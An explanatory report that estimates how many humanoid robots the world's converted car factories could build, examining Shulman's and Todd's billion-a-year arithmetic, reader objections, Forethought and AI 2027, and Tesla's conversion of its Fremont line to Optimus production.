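# How many humanoid robots could the world's car factories make?

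## What the car industry makes and what a humanoid robot is made of

A humanoid robot is roughly the size and shape of a person, with two arms and hands and usually legs. If AI could run robot bodies well, the number of bodies would limit what it could do in the physical world. Car factories are an obvious place to look for more of them, because the motor industry builds close to 100 million vehicles a year and few other industries make such heavy, complex machines in such numbers. Some carmakers and writers on AI have proposed conversion, which means switching the plants, machines, workers and suppliers that now make cars to making humanoids. The best-known estimate is that this would produce about a billion robots a year.

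### World vehicle output

The standard count of vehicle production comes from OICA, the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers, which collects figures from national trade associations. OICA's *World Motor Vehicle Production by Country/Region and Type* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 96,383,650 vehicles. This is a slight undercount, since the German figure covers only cars and a few truck and bus makers do not report. Output rose 3.9% from 2024, according to OICA's *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, and Asia and Oceania produced 61% of the total. China built 34.5 million vehicles, nearly as many as Europe and the Americas together. The record is still the 96.87 million built in 2018, according to the yearly series reprinted in *主要国・地域の自動車生産・販売動向* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

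About a quarter of these vehicles are commercial vehicles by OICA's definition. OICA's table lists 71,331,960 passenger cars for 2025, as reproduced in *Global Car Market Rebalancing* (2026), an article in Fastener World, a trade magazine for makers of screws and bolts. That leaves about 25.05 million commercial vehicles, most of them small. For the first nine months of the year, OICA counted 15.5 million light commercial vehicles, 2.8 million heavy trucks and 231,500 buses, according to UNN's *Global car production grew by 4% in 2025*. Heavy trucks and buses therefore make up less than 5% of all vehicles by number, though each weighs many times as much as a car.

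Published estimates of robot output start from vehicle counts of 60 to 90 million, and much of that spread comes from how statisticians separate cars from light trucks. American statistics count pickups and most sport-utility vehicles as trucks. US plants assembled only 1.28 million "autos" in 2025 and 8.89 million trucks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), and OICA's car count uses almost exactly the same low American figure. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, uses data from the research firm S&P Global Mobility, which classifies vehicles differently. ACEA's *Economic and Market Report* (2026) gives 11.2 million cars for North America, where OICA gives 2.4 million, and 78.7 million for the world. The German association, VDA, goes further and counts all American light trucks as cars. Its *Automobile Production* gives 79.8 million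 for 2024, against 67.9 million under OICA's narrower definition. ECG's *Market Outlook 2026 for Cars and Light Commercials*, which also draws on S&P, puts 2025 production of light vehicles, meaning cars and vans together, at 92.4 million.

| What the count covers, 2025 | Vehicles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars, with most American SUVs left out | 71.3 million | OICA's table in Fastener World |
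| Passenger cars, with many American SUVs included | 78.7 million | ACEA |
| Cars and vans | 92.4 million | ECG |
| All motor vehicles | 96.4 million | OICA |

An estimate that starts near 60 million probably uses OICA's count of cars alone from a poor year, such as 2022, when 61.6 million were made. One that starts near 90 million uses a count of light vehicles or of all vehicles. The wider counts are better for a question about factories, because pickup plants have the same kinds of presses, welding lines and paint ovens as saloon plants.

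### From steel roll to finished car

Toyota's online factory tour shows the usual sequence, which begins with stamping. Sheet steel comes in rolls, each enough for about 300 cars. Every car needs more than a dozen types of steel, including hard steel around the cabin and softer steel where the body should crumple in a crash. Shaping a panel takes four steps. The first presses the sheet into a die, a heavy mould in the shape of the part. The second cuts off the excess, and the last two bend and drill the panel. Each step takes three seconds and applies 1,600 tons of force. Skilled workers adjust the dies by hand, a thousandth of a millimetre at a time.

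The body shop then joins the floor, sides and roof at as many as 4,000 points, and special robots add more than 500 welds for strength, according to Toyota. Most are spot welds, in which two electrodes squeeze the sheets together and an electric current melts the metal between them. The shop uses arc welding where the electrodes cannot reach, and lasers to join sheets of different thickness. It also hangs the doors at this stage, deliberately setting them slightly out of line because the weight of the glass and fittings added later will pull them down into place.

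Painting starts with a wash, since a trace of oil or dust can spoil the finish. The whole body goes into a bath of rust-resistant paint, and an electric current makes the paint cling to the steel. People and robots then seal the joints. The body next gets a middle coat, a colour coat and a clear coat, and at Toyota it bakes for 20 minutes at 150°C.

Final assembly turns the painted shell into a car. Toyota installs about 3,000 parts in each vehicle on a line about a kilometre long. It removes the doors to make room to work, then installs the wiring and ceiling liner, followed by the engine, brakes and other undercarriage parts, the bumpers and tyres, the windscreen and the seats, and then refits the doors. Battery-electric cars also get their battery packs at this stage. Engines and other power units come from a separate process, which Toyota divides into casting (pouring molten metal into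 a mould), forging (pressing metal into shape), machining (cutting it to exact size) and assembly.

A car has more than 30,000 parts by Toyota's count, ten times as many as are installed on the assembly line. Most of the 30,000 must therefore reach the line inside larger units, such as a complete seat or engine. Other companies do much of the work on those units, and the industry sorts them into tiers. Tier-one suppliers sell whole systems, such as seats or steering gear, to the carmaker. Tier-two suppliers sell components such as bearings and small motors to tier one, and the tiers below them provide castings, fasteners and raw material. More than a hundred suppliers deliver parts to Toyota's plants every day, and about 60,000 contribute to its production in Japan.

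Suppliers create 75% of a vehicle's value, according to CLEPA's *Securing Europe's automotive competitiveness for jobs and value creation*. CLEPA is the European suppliers' lobby and has an interest in a high number, but a large share is to be expected because so many parts reach the assembly line ready-made. If the figure is right, the carmakers' presses, body shops, paint ovens and assembly lines account for only a quarter of the value, and converting only the carmakers' factories would leave out most of the industry.

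### Capacity and output

The 96.4 million vehicles built in 2025 are the industry's output. Its installed capacity is the number of vehicles that plants could build in a year if they ran fully. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* define capacity as the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming enough parts and materials are available. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* makes clear that this is a sustainable maximum, so a plant that cancels maintenance and works every Sunday may exceed its capacity for a month without increasing that capacity. The utilization rate is output divided by capacity.

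Tesla publishes both its capacity and its production. The installed capacities it listed for its vehicle lines in the second quarter of 2026 add up to a little over 2.37 million vehicles a year, though the list warns "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate". Tesla built 451,758 vehicles in that quarter (Tesla, 2026), an annual rate of about 1.81 million, or 76% of capacity.

Tesla's production lines vary widely in how much of their capacity they use. Those for the Model 3 and Model Y, its two high-volume cars, ran at about 83% of capacity. In Texas, Tesla also has lines for the Cybertruck, a pickup, and the Cybercab, a driverless taxi, with a combined capacity of more than 250,000 vehicles a year. All its models other than the 3 and the Y totaled 8,822 vehicles in the quarter, or about 35,000 a year at that rate. A new line can fall this far short of capacity during its ramp, the climb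 from its first units to its designed rate, and an older line can do so because it has too few buyers.

World output fluctuates in the same way. In JETRO's figures, it fell from 96.9 million vehicles in 2018 to 77.4 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and recovered to 93.5 million by 2023. Temporary closures and lost orders explain that dip far better than any loss of factories. Estimates of the industry's capacity based on one year's output will therefore tend to be too low.

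### Inside a humanoid

*Humanoid robots* (2026), by the consulting firm Roland Berger, divides humanoids into two broad classes. Advanced models stand 165 to 180 cm tall, weigh 65 to 80 kg and suit complex industrial work. Entry-level models stand 120 to 140 cm, weigh 30 to 40 kg and handle a limited range of simple tasks. Roland Berger expects advanced models to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, with parts costing about $11,000, and entry-level models to sell for $8,000 to $10,000, with parts costing about $3,900. The difference between the price and the cost of parts has to cover assembly, overheads, energy and labour, among other things.

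The frame serves as the robot's skeleton. Manufacturers cast or machine it from aluminium and steel, and use PEEK, a strong heat-resistant plastic, where they want to save weight. PEEK costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics.

A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, the units that drive its joints. Each normally combines an electric motor, gearing or a screw, bearings, an encoder (a sensor that measures position) and the electronics that power the motor. Many also have a sensor for torque, or twisting force. An electric motor small enough to fit inside an elbow spins fast but with little torque, so a gear reducer converts its output into the slow, strong movement the elbow needs.

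Most current humanoids use one of two kinds of reducer. In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug presses the cup's teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only that difference. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets, friction aside, a hundred times the motor's torque. A cycloidal reducer has a lobed disc in place of the cup. An off-centre shaft rolls the disc around inside a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than the ring has pins, so it slips back by one lobe for each turn of the shaft. Roland Berger expects a shift towards cycloidal reducers and disc-shaped "axial flux" motors, but thinks both need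 another one to three years to mature.

Some joints work better with a straight push or pull than a twist. For these, a designer can choose a linear actuator, in which a screw turns the motor's rotation into straight-line motion. The planetary roller screw is a particularly strong type of screw. Several slim threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a threaded nut, and as the screw turns, the nut travels along it. The load spreads over many points of contact between the threads, so a compact screw can bear large forces and the shock of footsteps. To share the load this way, the threads on the screw, rollers and nut must match very closely, which requires precision grinding.

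A humanoid's hands have jointed fingers, often moved by tendons, which are cables that run back to the motors. Designers can give every finger joint its own motor or have one motor move several joints, which saves parts but reduces dexterity. Roland Berger estimates that an advanced hand lasts less than a year in volume use. Their sense of touch also falls short of a human hand's, which would take more than 100 sensors to match. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, considers flexible hands the biggest bottleneck in humanoid hardware. In Roland Berger's cost estimate for an advanced robot, the body's actuators cost $4,000 and the hands about $1,400, together half the bill of materials (the full list of parts with their costs).

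The rest is closer to existing consumer and automotive electronics. The robot sees with cameras and depth sensors, and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, helps it balance. Lithium-ion cells supply power, with circuits to monitor their charge and a cooling system. One charge now lasts two to eight hours, and the industry is aiming for 16 hours by 2028, if it can achieve that without a heavier pack. The on-board computer must perform more than 200 trillion operations a second to run the AI models locally. It has to coordinate movement across 30 to 50 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement, and make corrections every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Between 30 and 50 cables, sometimes more, must pass through joints that bend repeatedly.

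Fraunhofer IPA finds that humanoid robots have no common hardware architecture yet, and that their actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial demands for robustness, service life and cost. According to Roland Berger, the industry expects a first generation of designs to settle around 2028 or 2029, and the supply chain to mature only after that.

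## The case for a billion robots a year, calculated from mass

The billion-robot estimate is based on the total weight of the cars the industry makes. A car weighs about as much as 19 humanoids, so the industry, which makes tens of millions of cars a year, already shapes and assembles enough metal, plastic and electronics for about a billion robots. The number it could actually make depends on how much of its ability to make cars would carry over to robots.

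### Shulman's estimate

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the estimate in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He was describing the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon out-think people in every field. Such systems could control robots expertly, but there would be few robots for them to control. Makers of industrial robots were building hundreds of thousands of machines a year, with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers were building more than 60 million cars a year, with revenue of more than $2 trillion. Shulman said that if the car industry switched to robots and kept producing the same mass of machines, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

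Shulman did not specify the weights. At 1,500 kg each, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kg, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots. That leaves almost no margin for losses in switching from cars to robots, although 60 million is at the low end of the usual vehicle counts.

Shulman accepted that a kilogram of high-end robot is worth more than a kilogram of car, but he expected AI to bring the cost down. He argued that most of the wage bill pays for skill and education, and only a small part for lifting and fastening. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, which AI could do instead. The savings would have to extend far beyond the carmakers, because suppliers create most of a car's value, but Shulman was imagining AI at work throughout the economy.

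People would do the remaining manual work under AI direction. An untrained worker could wear a smartphone on a headset, through which an AI would watch the job and explain each movement. Shulman supposed that physical motions make up perhaps 10% of work today, so a rich country could increase its manual labour about tenfold by moving people out of offices. He also compared the world's average income, about $10,000 a year, with the $100,000 or more that skilled workers earn in rich countries. If AI coaching closed much of that gap, typical productivity might rise five or ten times. He called this view naive because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

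Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, later put numbers on the same idea. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical output would double from better individual work, triple from better-run firms and double again from people moving into manual jobs. Together these multiply output by twelve, which the paper rounds to about ten. The tripling is based on the gap between average and top firms. Some of that gap reflects better equipment, which coaching cannot supply, so Davidson and Hadshar chose a lower figure.

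Shulman thought hands would be the scarcest part of the robot. Wheels can replace legs in many jobs, but a good hand is expensive. He blamed the price partly on tiny production runs, and the tiny runs partly on software, because nobody orders dexterous hands in large numbers while no program can use them well. Better software would probably raise demand and cut prices, as Shulman expected, but it would not by itself make hands last longer. Roland Berger estimates that they last a year or less.

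Shulman then went from a billion robots a year to ten billion. The car industry is 2% or 3% of the world economy, so by his reckoning an industry ten times larger would equal roughly a third of it, and he expected AI to have made the whole economy far more productive by then. Buyers would have good reason to pay for the robots, because one that cost $50,000 and worked around the clock as well as a top factory worker could produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year and pay for itself in months.

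Expansion on this scale would need new factories. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output, but if the whole system has to double within a year, the first year's output must cover most of the cost. That raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman expected savings from scale, automation and better design to cancel out the increase. The ten-billion figure depends heavily on that guess, and the one-billion figure much less, because the car factories already exist.

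### Todd's calculation

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, turned Shulman's remark into explicit arithmetic in January 2025. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, multiplied 90 million cars by 1,500 kg to get 135 billion kg of cars a year. At 80 kg each, the same mass would make 1.69 billion robots. He then assumed a "conversion efficiency" of 50%, which gives 0.84 billion, and rounded the result to about a billion. As a formula:

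robots per year = vehicles × weight of a car × conversion efficiency ÷ weight of a robot

With Todd's inputs, factories could make 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 = 9.4 robots for each car they stop making. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at his values.

| Input changed | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| None (Todd's own inputs) | 0.84 billion |
| 60 million vehicles, as in Shulman's estimate | 0.56 billion |
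| 96.4 million vehicles, OICA's total for 2025 | 0.90 billion |
| Cars of 1,200 kg | 0.68 billion |
| Cars of 2,000 kg | 1.13 billion |
| Robots of 65 kg, the lightest of Roland Berger's advanced class | 1.04 billion |
| Robots of 35 kg, typical of its entry-level class | 1.93 billion |
| Conversion efficiency of 100% | 1.69 billion |
| Conversion efficiency of 25% | 0.42 billion |
| Conversion efficiency of 10% | 0.17 billion |

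The vehicle count and the car's weight hardly matter at this level of precision. Assuming a lighter robot raises the estimate considerably, but the 35 kg models are too limited for the physical jobs Todd had in mind. Conversion efficiency matters most, because it could plausibly be a tenth or a half and is the only input nobody has measured.

Todd gave no source for the 50% and did not say what it covers. It could account for scrapped material, the extra work in each kilogram of robot, or plants that cannot convert. Several such losses would multiply together. If half the industry kept making cars and each kilogram of robot took twice as much work as a kilogram of car, the effective efficiency would be 25%. If half of the remaining plants also proved unsuitable, it would be 12.5%, and output would be about 210 million robots a year. Todd called his figures order-of-magnitude estimates and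 asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

The strongest point in favour of the mass argument is that the car industry is so much larger than robot-making that even a very poor conversion would transform the supply. At 10% efficiency instead of 50%, the converted industry would still make 170 million robots a year, compared with the 10,000 or so that Todd believed manufacturers were making when he wrote. He thought the conversion might take less than five years. Without car factories, he calculated, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

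### What the robots would cost

A billion robots a year would need buyers, and Todd started from a price of about $100,000 each. Manufacturing costs usually fall as output grows. In solar power, he noted, each doubling of production went with a 20% fall in cost, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. He took 20% for robots:

cost after *n* doublings = $100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

A thousandfold increase in output, to ten million robots a year, is about ten doublings. This brings the cost down to $10,700, which Todd rounded to $10,000 and compared to the cost of making a car. Roland Berger forecasts that the parts for an advanced robot will cost about $11,000 in 2035, a similar figure, although it leaves out assembly and overheads.

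Todd thought the cost could fall further. He estimated that a humanoid uses about a tenth of the material in a car, so it might eventually cost a tenth as much, or $1,000. He doubled this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. Like the mass argument, his estimate starts by assuming that a robot costs roughly as much per kilogram as a car. The cost curve gives a similar figure. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, and if the cost falls 20% with each doubling, a robot would cost about $2,500. Divided among a billion robots, the car industry's present revenue is about $2,000 each, so at that price the world could buy them for little more than it now spends on cars.

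The result depends heavily on the rate of decline. After ten doublings, a 5% rate would leave the cost at about $60,000, while a 40% rate would cut it to about $600. At a billion robots a year, the 40% rate would give a cost of about $20, less than that of the metal, so that rate could not last. Todd's 20% is a reasonable middle value. It halves the cost every 3.1 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar report that halving takes three doublings for the economy as a whole, one to two and a half for hardware industries, and two to ten for energy. They say they have no trustworthy data for robots.

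Todd next worked out the cost per hour. A $10,000 robot that runs day and night for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, and a $2,000 robot costs $0.08. He allowed a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles those figures. Electricity adds about $0.03 an hour if the robot draws 0.3 kW, as Tesla's Optimus does, and power costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but Todd expected efficiency to improve threefold each year, which would cut that to about $0.015 after six years. He concluded that a robot would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and perhaps less than $0.20.

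One reader thought Todd had badly underestimated repairs. The reader pointed out that an American car covers about 45,000 miles in three years, but one driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million, and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions. On that basis, maintenance could cost 220% of the purchase price instead of 10%. Todd replied that there would be robot repair shops everywhere by then, but accepted that his estimate of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. The objection makes little difference to the case. Even if a $10,000 robot needed $22,000 of repairs every year, purchase and maintenance together would cost only about $2.90 an hour, compared with the $13 to $26 that American labourers earn, according to the pay data that Davidson and Hadshar use.

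Todd expected demand at such prices to reach about a billion robots a year quickly, because billions of people do physical jobs. He thought it might later reach ten billion a year. If each robot lasted three years, making a billion a year would maintain a stock of three billion. This forecast assumes that the robots can do a person's job. Todd expected early models to be clumsy and to sell in smaller numbers, and he warned that safety rules or a public backlash could hold demand down for longer.

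### Objections from Todd's readers

The fullest discussion of the estimate was in a 2025 thread on the forum LessWrong, whose title begins *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One participant pointed out that people would still want cars, and would want them more as fewer came onto the market. Todd answered that converting only half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year. His reply is fair if the aim is to find the right order of magnitude, but it uses his rounded total, and his actual inputs give 0.42 billion.

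The same participant thought that a comparison by weight needed a large adjustment, because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a whole car. Another expected the density of parts to require more machine time. Todd agreed that the conversion efficiency needed better evidence, and suggested that robots might be easier to make in one respect, because their parts are lighter. Lighter parts are easier to lift, weld and move along a line, but their lightness doesn't speed up grinding the threads of a roller screw or cutting the teeth of a small gear reducer.

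According to another comment, a kilogram of robot might take twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, because humanoids need lighter and costlier materials and more joints. Most of the robot's weight would need about as much work per kilogram as a car, and a small fraction would need ten times as much. The average is exactly double if that fraction is a ninth, but it is very sensitive to the fraction's size. If the fraction is a third, the average is four times as much, and the mass of the world's cars would convert into 0.42 billion robots.

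Todd called a factor of two reasonable and wrote that he "should have thrown it in". His wording suggests that he added the 50% to the published calculation after this exchange. If so, the figure comes from a forum comment rather than a study of factories, and it covers only the extra processing. The cars that people would still want have to be subtracted from the total separately.

Other participants defended the comparison. One argued that cars and humanoids share their basic components, including batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and need roughly similar precision. Neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. A humanoid also doesn't need some of the most expensive machinery in a car plant, such as the giant presses that cast large sections of a car body in one piece. But this last point also weakens the comparison, because the mass calculation counts all the metal this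 machinery shapes, even though it would add nothing to robot output.

Some readers in the thread raised the supply of lithium, rare earths and computing power, and Todd said he was especially keen to explore such bottlenecks. A commenter on Todd's original newsletter post argued that the factory is rarely what limits production, because large plants depend on whole regions of suppliers and a missing component can stop them. The commenter also expected every robot to need a long period of calibration, and thought that medical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers still largely build by hand, were better comparisons than cars. The commenter overstated part of the case by giving a humanoid 240 degrees of freedom, where Roland Berger counts 30 to 50. But the points about suppliers and calibration do not depend on that number, and a calculation based on weight leaves both out.

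Todd (2026) gives a wider range in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. He estimates that converted car factories could make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year, which puts a billion at the top of his range instead of the middle. With the weights from his earlier calculation, this range corresponds to a conversion efficiency between 6% and 59%.

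### Forethought and *AI 2027*

Davidson and Hadshar take up Todd's estimate in what they call a rough research note on the industrial explosion, a proposed feedback loop in which AI-run robots and factories build ever more robots and factories. They cite him in two footnotes. The first supports their claim that making millions of humanoids will take years even after someone develops a perfect one. The second supports their more optimistic expectation that existing factories and machines will switch to making robots during a transition period, so that the robot population can grow quickly before anyone has to build new plants. They refer the reader to Todd's post for how this switch might work.

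They estimate separately, without using the billion figure, that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. They base this partly on American manufacturers, which each year produce value equal to about half the value of their plant and equipment. An error in Todd's estimate would therefore change the starting point but not the growth rate. If car factories could make only 100 million robots a year instead of a billion, the robot population would need 3.3 extra doublings to catch up, which would take a little over three years at one doubling a year. The error would matter more if robots do not soon build robot factories, because converted car plants may then provide most of the supply, and their output would be nine-tenths lower.

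These works do not confirm one another independently, because the calculation behind the idea they repeat is Todd's few lines of arithmetic. Todd told LessWrong readers that his post contained little new to anyone who had followed Shulman. Forethought cites Todd. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) refer readers of *AI 2027* to Forethought's treatment of the industrial explosion, which they say they basically agree with.

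*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about superhuman AI, presented as one possible future among many. In the version where the race to build AI continues, superintelligent systems run special economic zones in America and China from 2028. They convert existing factories to make many kinds of robot, much as governments converted car plants to make aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, but faster. The robots then help build better factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million new robots a month.

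That is a rate of 12 million a year, little more than 1% of the billion in Todd's estimate. At his rate of 9.4 robots per car, it would take the capacity that now makes 1.3 million cars a year, which is less than Tesla produces. *AI 2027* relies mainly on growth, so it does not need the whole car industry to convert. It gives the zones a doubling time of about a year if they had to supply themselves, and a shorter one while they can trade with the rest of the economy. If production doubled once a year, going from 12 million robots a year to a billion would take more than six years, though in the story growth keeps accelerating.

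They also note that the cars a modern plant turns out within twelve months weigh at least as much as the plant itself, so a fully robotic economy might be able to reproduce itself in a similar time. Like Todd's calculation, this treats a kilogram of one machine as roughly equivalent to a kilogram of another. But a factory contains presses, machine tools and control systems that no car plant makes, and some of them take far more work per kilogram than a car does.

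## What carmakers promise, and what Tesla's Fremont conversion has shown

In May 2026 Tesla stopped building its two oldest models at its factory in Fremont, California, and began converting their part of the plant to build Optimus, its humanoid robot. It has since removed a working car line, installed a robot line in the same space and started production. Shulman and Todd assumed that such conversions were possible but left open what they would involve, and Fremont now provides some evidence on both points.

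### The carmakers' case

Carmakers argue that they already have most of what they need to make humanoids. Electric cars and humanoids share many basic components, as one of Todd's readers pointed out. Carmakers also own large factories and employ people who have taken complicated products from a prototype to hundreds of thousands of units a year. They can also be their own first customers, because people in their plants still do a lot of repetitive handling work.

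Tesla (2026) extended the argument to software on its second-quarter earnings call in July. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, said that the team behind Tesla's self-driving software now also works on Optimus. He said both use the same approach, with a single AI system that takes in camera images and puts out control signals. He argued that a human shape lets the robot learn by watching people, and that Tesla has plenty of factory workers for it to watch. A separate team records a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations.

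Hyundai Motor Group bought control of Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the Atlas humanoid, in 2021. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Hyundai said it would be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028, with actuators from its parts-making affiliate, Hyundai Mobis. It would build the robots in a new factory and leave its car plants unchanged. Hyundai and its sister company Kia sell about seven million vehicles a year, so the plan amounts to one robot for about every 230 vehicles.

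The Chinese carmaker XPeng is also developing a humanoid. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, an article for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, Lambert (2026) judged that XPeng and Boston Dynamics look at least as far along as Tesla. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that nobody is close to Tesla.

### Tesla's targets and its earlier forecasts

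Tesla's targets are much larger than Hyundai's. On a call in January 2026, it said it would stop making the Model S and Model X and turn their lines into an Optimus factory with a target of a million robots a year, according to a summary by MarketBeat (2026), a stock-market news site. That is ten robots for every car the old lines could make. Tesla is also building a second Optimus plant beside its car factory in Texas, with a long-term target of ten million robots a year. On the July call, Musk described the ten million as aspirational and called scaling production "insanely difficult".

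Musk had gone further at Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, when he talked of a later line for 100 million robots a year and perhaps eventually a billion. A billion is also Shulman's and Todd's figure. Making a billion a year would take a thousand lines of the size planned for Fremont, or a hundred plants of the size planned for Texas.

Tesla's forecasts for nearer dates have a poor record. In July 2024 Musk hoped to be making Optimus in high volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he predicted roughly 10,000 robots that year. Electrek reported in April 2026 that Tesla had missed that target entirely. Musk had admitted in January 2026 that none of its robots were yet doing useful work in Tesla's factories. The investors' news service Longport describes a more modest plan for 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and says Tesla reportedly dropped the 2025 figure because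 of trouble with the robot's hand. In the January 2026 article *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*, Hawkins thought it unlikely that Tesla had made even the 5,000.

Tesla's plan to build 50,000 robots in 2026 was out of reach well before the year ended. It would have required nearly 1,000 a week from the start of January, but in April Tesla had not yet closed the car line, and by then Musk was refusing to give any target for the year. Tesla had also promised to show its third-generation robot, the one meant for mass production, in the first quarter of 2026. In December the launch was eight months late and still had no date, according to *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

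The same article reports that Musk expects Optimus to bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run. That gives Tesla a strong motive to continue the project after missing target dates. It also gives Musk a motive to sound optimistic about the project to investors, which makes the more cautious statements of 2026 easier to believe.

### Closing one line and building another

Sales of the Model S and Model X, both large, expensive cars, had fallen to about 30,000 a year, while Tesla used to list their line's capacity at 100,000. Tesla's production figures combine the two models with the Cybertruck and other low-volume vehicles. In the four quarters to March 2026, Tesla built 50,514 vehicles in this group, or 3% of its total production, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Even if all of these had been Model S or X cars, the line would have run at half its capacity. Tesla therefore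 gave up very little output by closing it, which would not be true of a busy line.

Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that production of the two cars ended in early May. By one figure, dismantling the line took 46 days, which would mean the work ended in the second half of June. Tesla's second-quarter report gives no day count but is consistent with that date. In it, Tesla said it had decommissioned the car lines and was installing its first-generation Optimus lines, with production to start "soon". Tesla listed the project's status as "construction", a term it uses for installing tools as well as for work on the building and its infrastructure.

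Tesla kept mainly the building, presumably with its power supply, and the staff. It moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X to the robot programme, along with dozens more from the Model Y, according to Lambert. These people know how to set up stations, trace defects and train new operators, and Tesla did not have to recruit them. Tesla removed the Model S and X lines, and its second-quarter report mentions no car-making equipment carried over to the robot line. Robot production may still use some, because Fremont can still build more than 550,000 Model 3s and Model Ys a year, and a press or machine tool that serves those cars could also make robot parts.

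The spending also resembles that for a new factory more than a refit. MarketBeat's summary of the January call lists Optimus among six new factories, for which Tesla planned more than $20 billion of capital spending in 2026. In July the company expected to spend more than $25 billion. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Tesla had cut the forecast to about $20 billion by October. These totals also cover cars, batteries, chips and data centres, so they put only a loose upper limit on the cost of the Fremont line.

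On October 21 Tesla announced that production had begun on the high-volume line, about five and a half months after the last Model S and X. It described these robots as the first it had built to production quality. Tesla also said it would keep changing the hardware and the process, but had shown the process to be suitable for a commercial product, according to 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, a report for the Chinese news service Yicai. A month earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported that the version Tesla is now building is not the one it plans to sell, and that the commercial version must first pass stricter tests of durability and reliability, according to Lambert's summary. Both accounts could be true if the process works and the robot still needs improving.

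### How many robots Tesla is making

Tesla has not published an output figure, so the best numbers come from The Information's September report. The table compares them with the rate Tesla designed the line for. The calculations use 50 working weeks a year and count "a few dozen" as 40 and "several hundred" as 300 to 500.

| Period | Robots a week | Yearly rate | Share of designed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
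| Second quarter of 2026 | A few dozen | About 2,000 | 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Several hundred | 15,000 to 25,000 | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Reported aim for the end of 2026 | More than 1,000 | More than 50,000 | More than 5% |
| Designed rate | 20,000 | 1 million | 100% |

At the designed rate, a finished robot would leave the line every 30 seconds, day and night, compared with one every 20 minutes at 500 a week.

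The tenfold rise between spring and August is a poor measure of the converted line. Tesla spent most of the second quarter removing the old line, and The Information says that quarter's robots came from small-batch testing. The August robots may not have come from a finished line either, since managers were still working towards a continuous automated one. The first reliable measure will be the line's output over a few months once its equipment is complete and the design has stopped changing.

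Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, and those that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. It has no fleet of robots gathering data as its customers' cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 500 a week, building them would take 20 to 40 weeks. Tesla can therefore use every robot it makes well into 2027 without selling any, and it has little reason to hurry to build more of a version it expects to replace.

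Tesla's third-quarter report lists the line's status as "Early Ramp" but leaves its capacity blank, as 易 noted. In its second-quarter report, Tesla gave capacities for a battery-cell plant in Nevada and two battery-material plants in Texas, all in early ramp, and explained that such figures include expected capacity. It could have entered a million robots a year for Fremont on the same basis. The third-quarter report also contains no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

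On the October call, Musk said that the "vast majority" of a line capable of a million robots a year was in place and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens (2026), *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, in the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. He expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need to run around the clock. 易 adds that investors should not expect large-scale sales in 2027.

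If Tesla does reach 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026, it will need a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings, to get to 20,000. To do that by late October 2027, the earliest date consistent with Musk's estimate, it would have to double output about every ten weeks.

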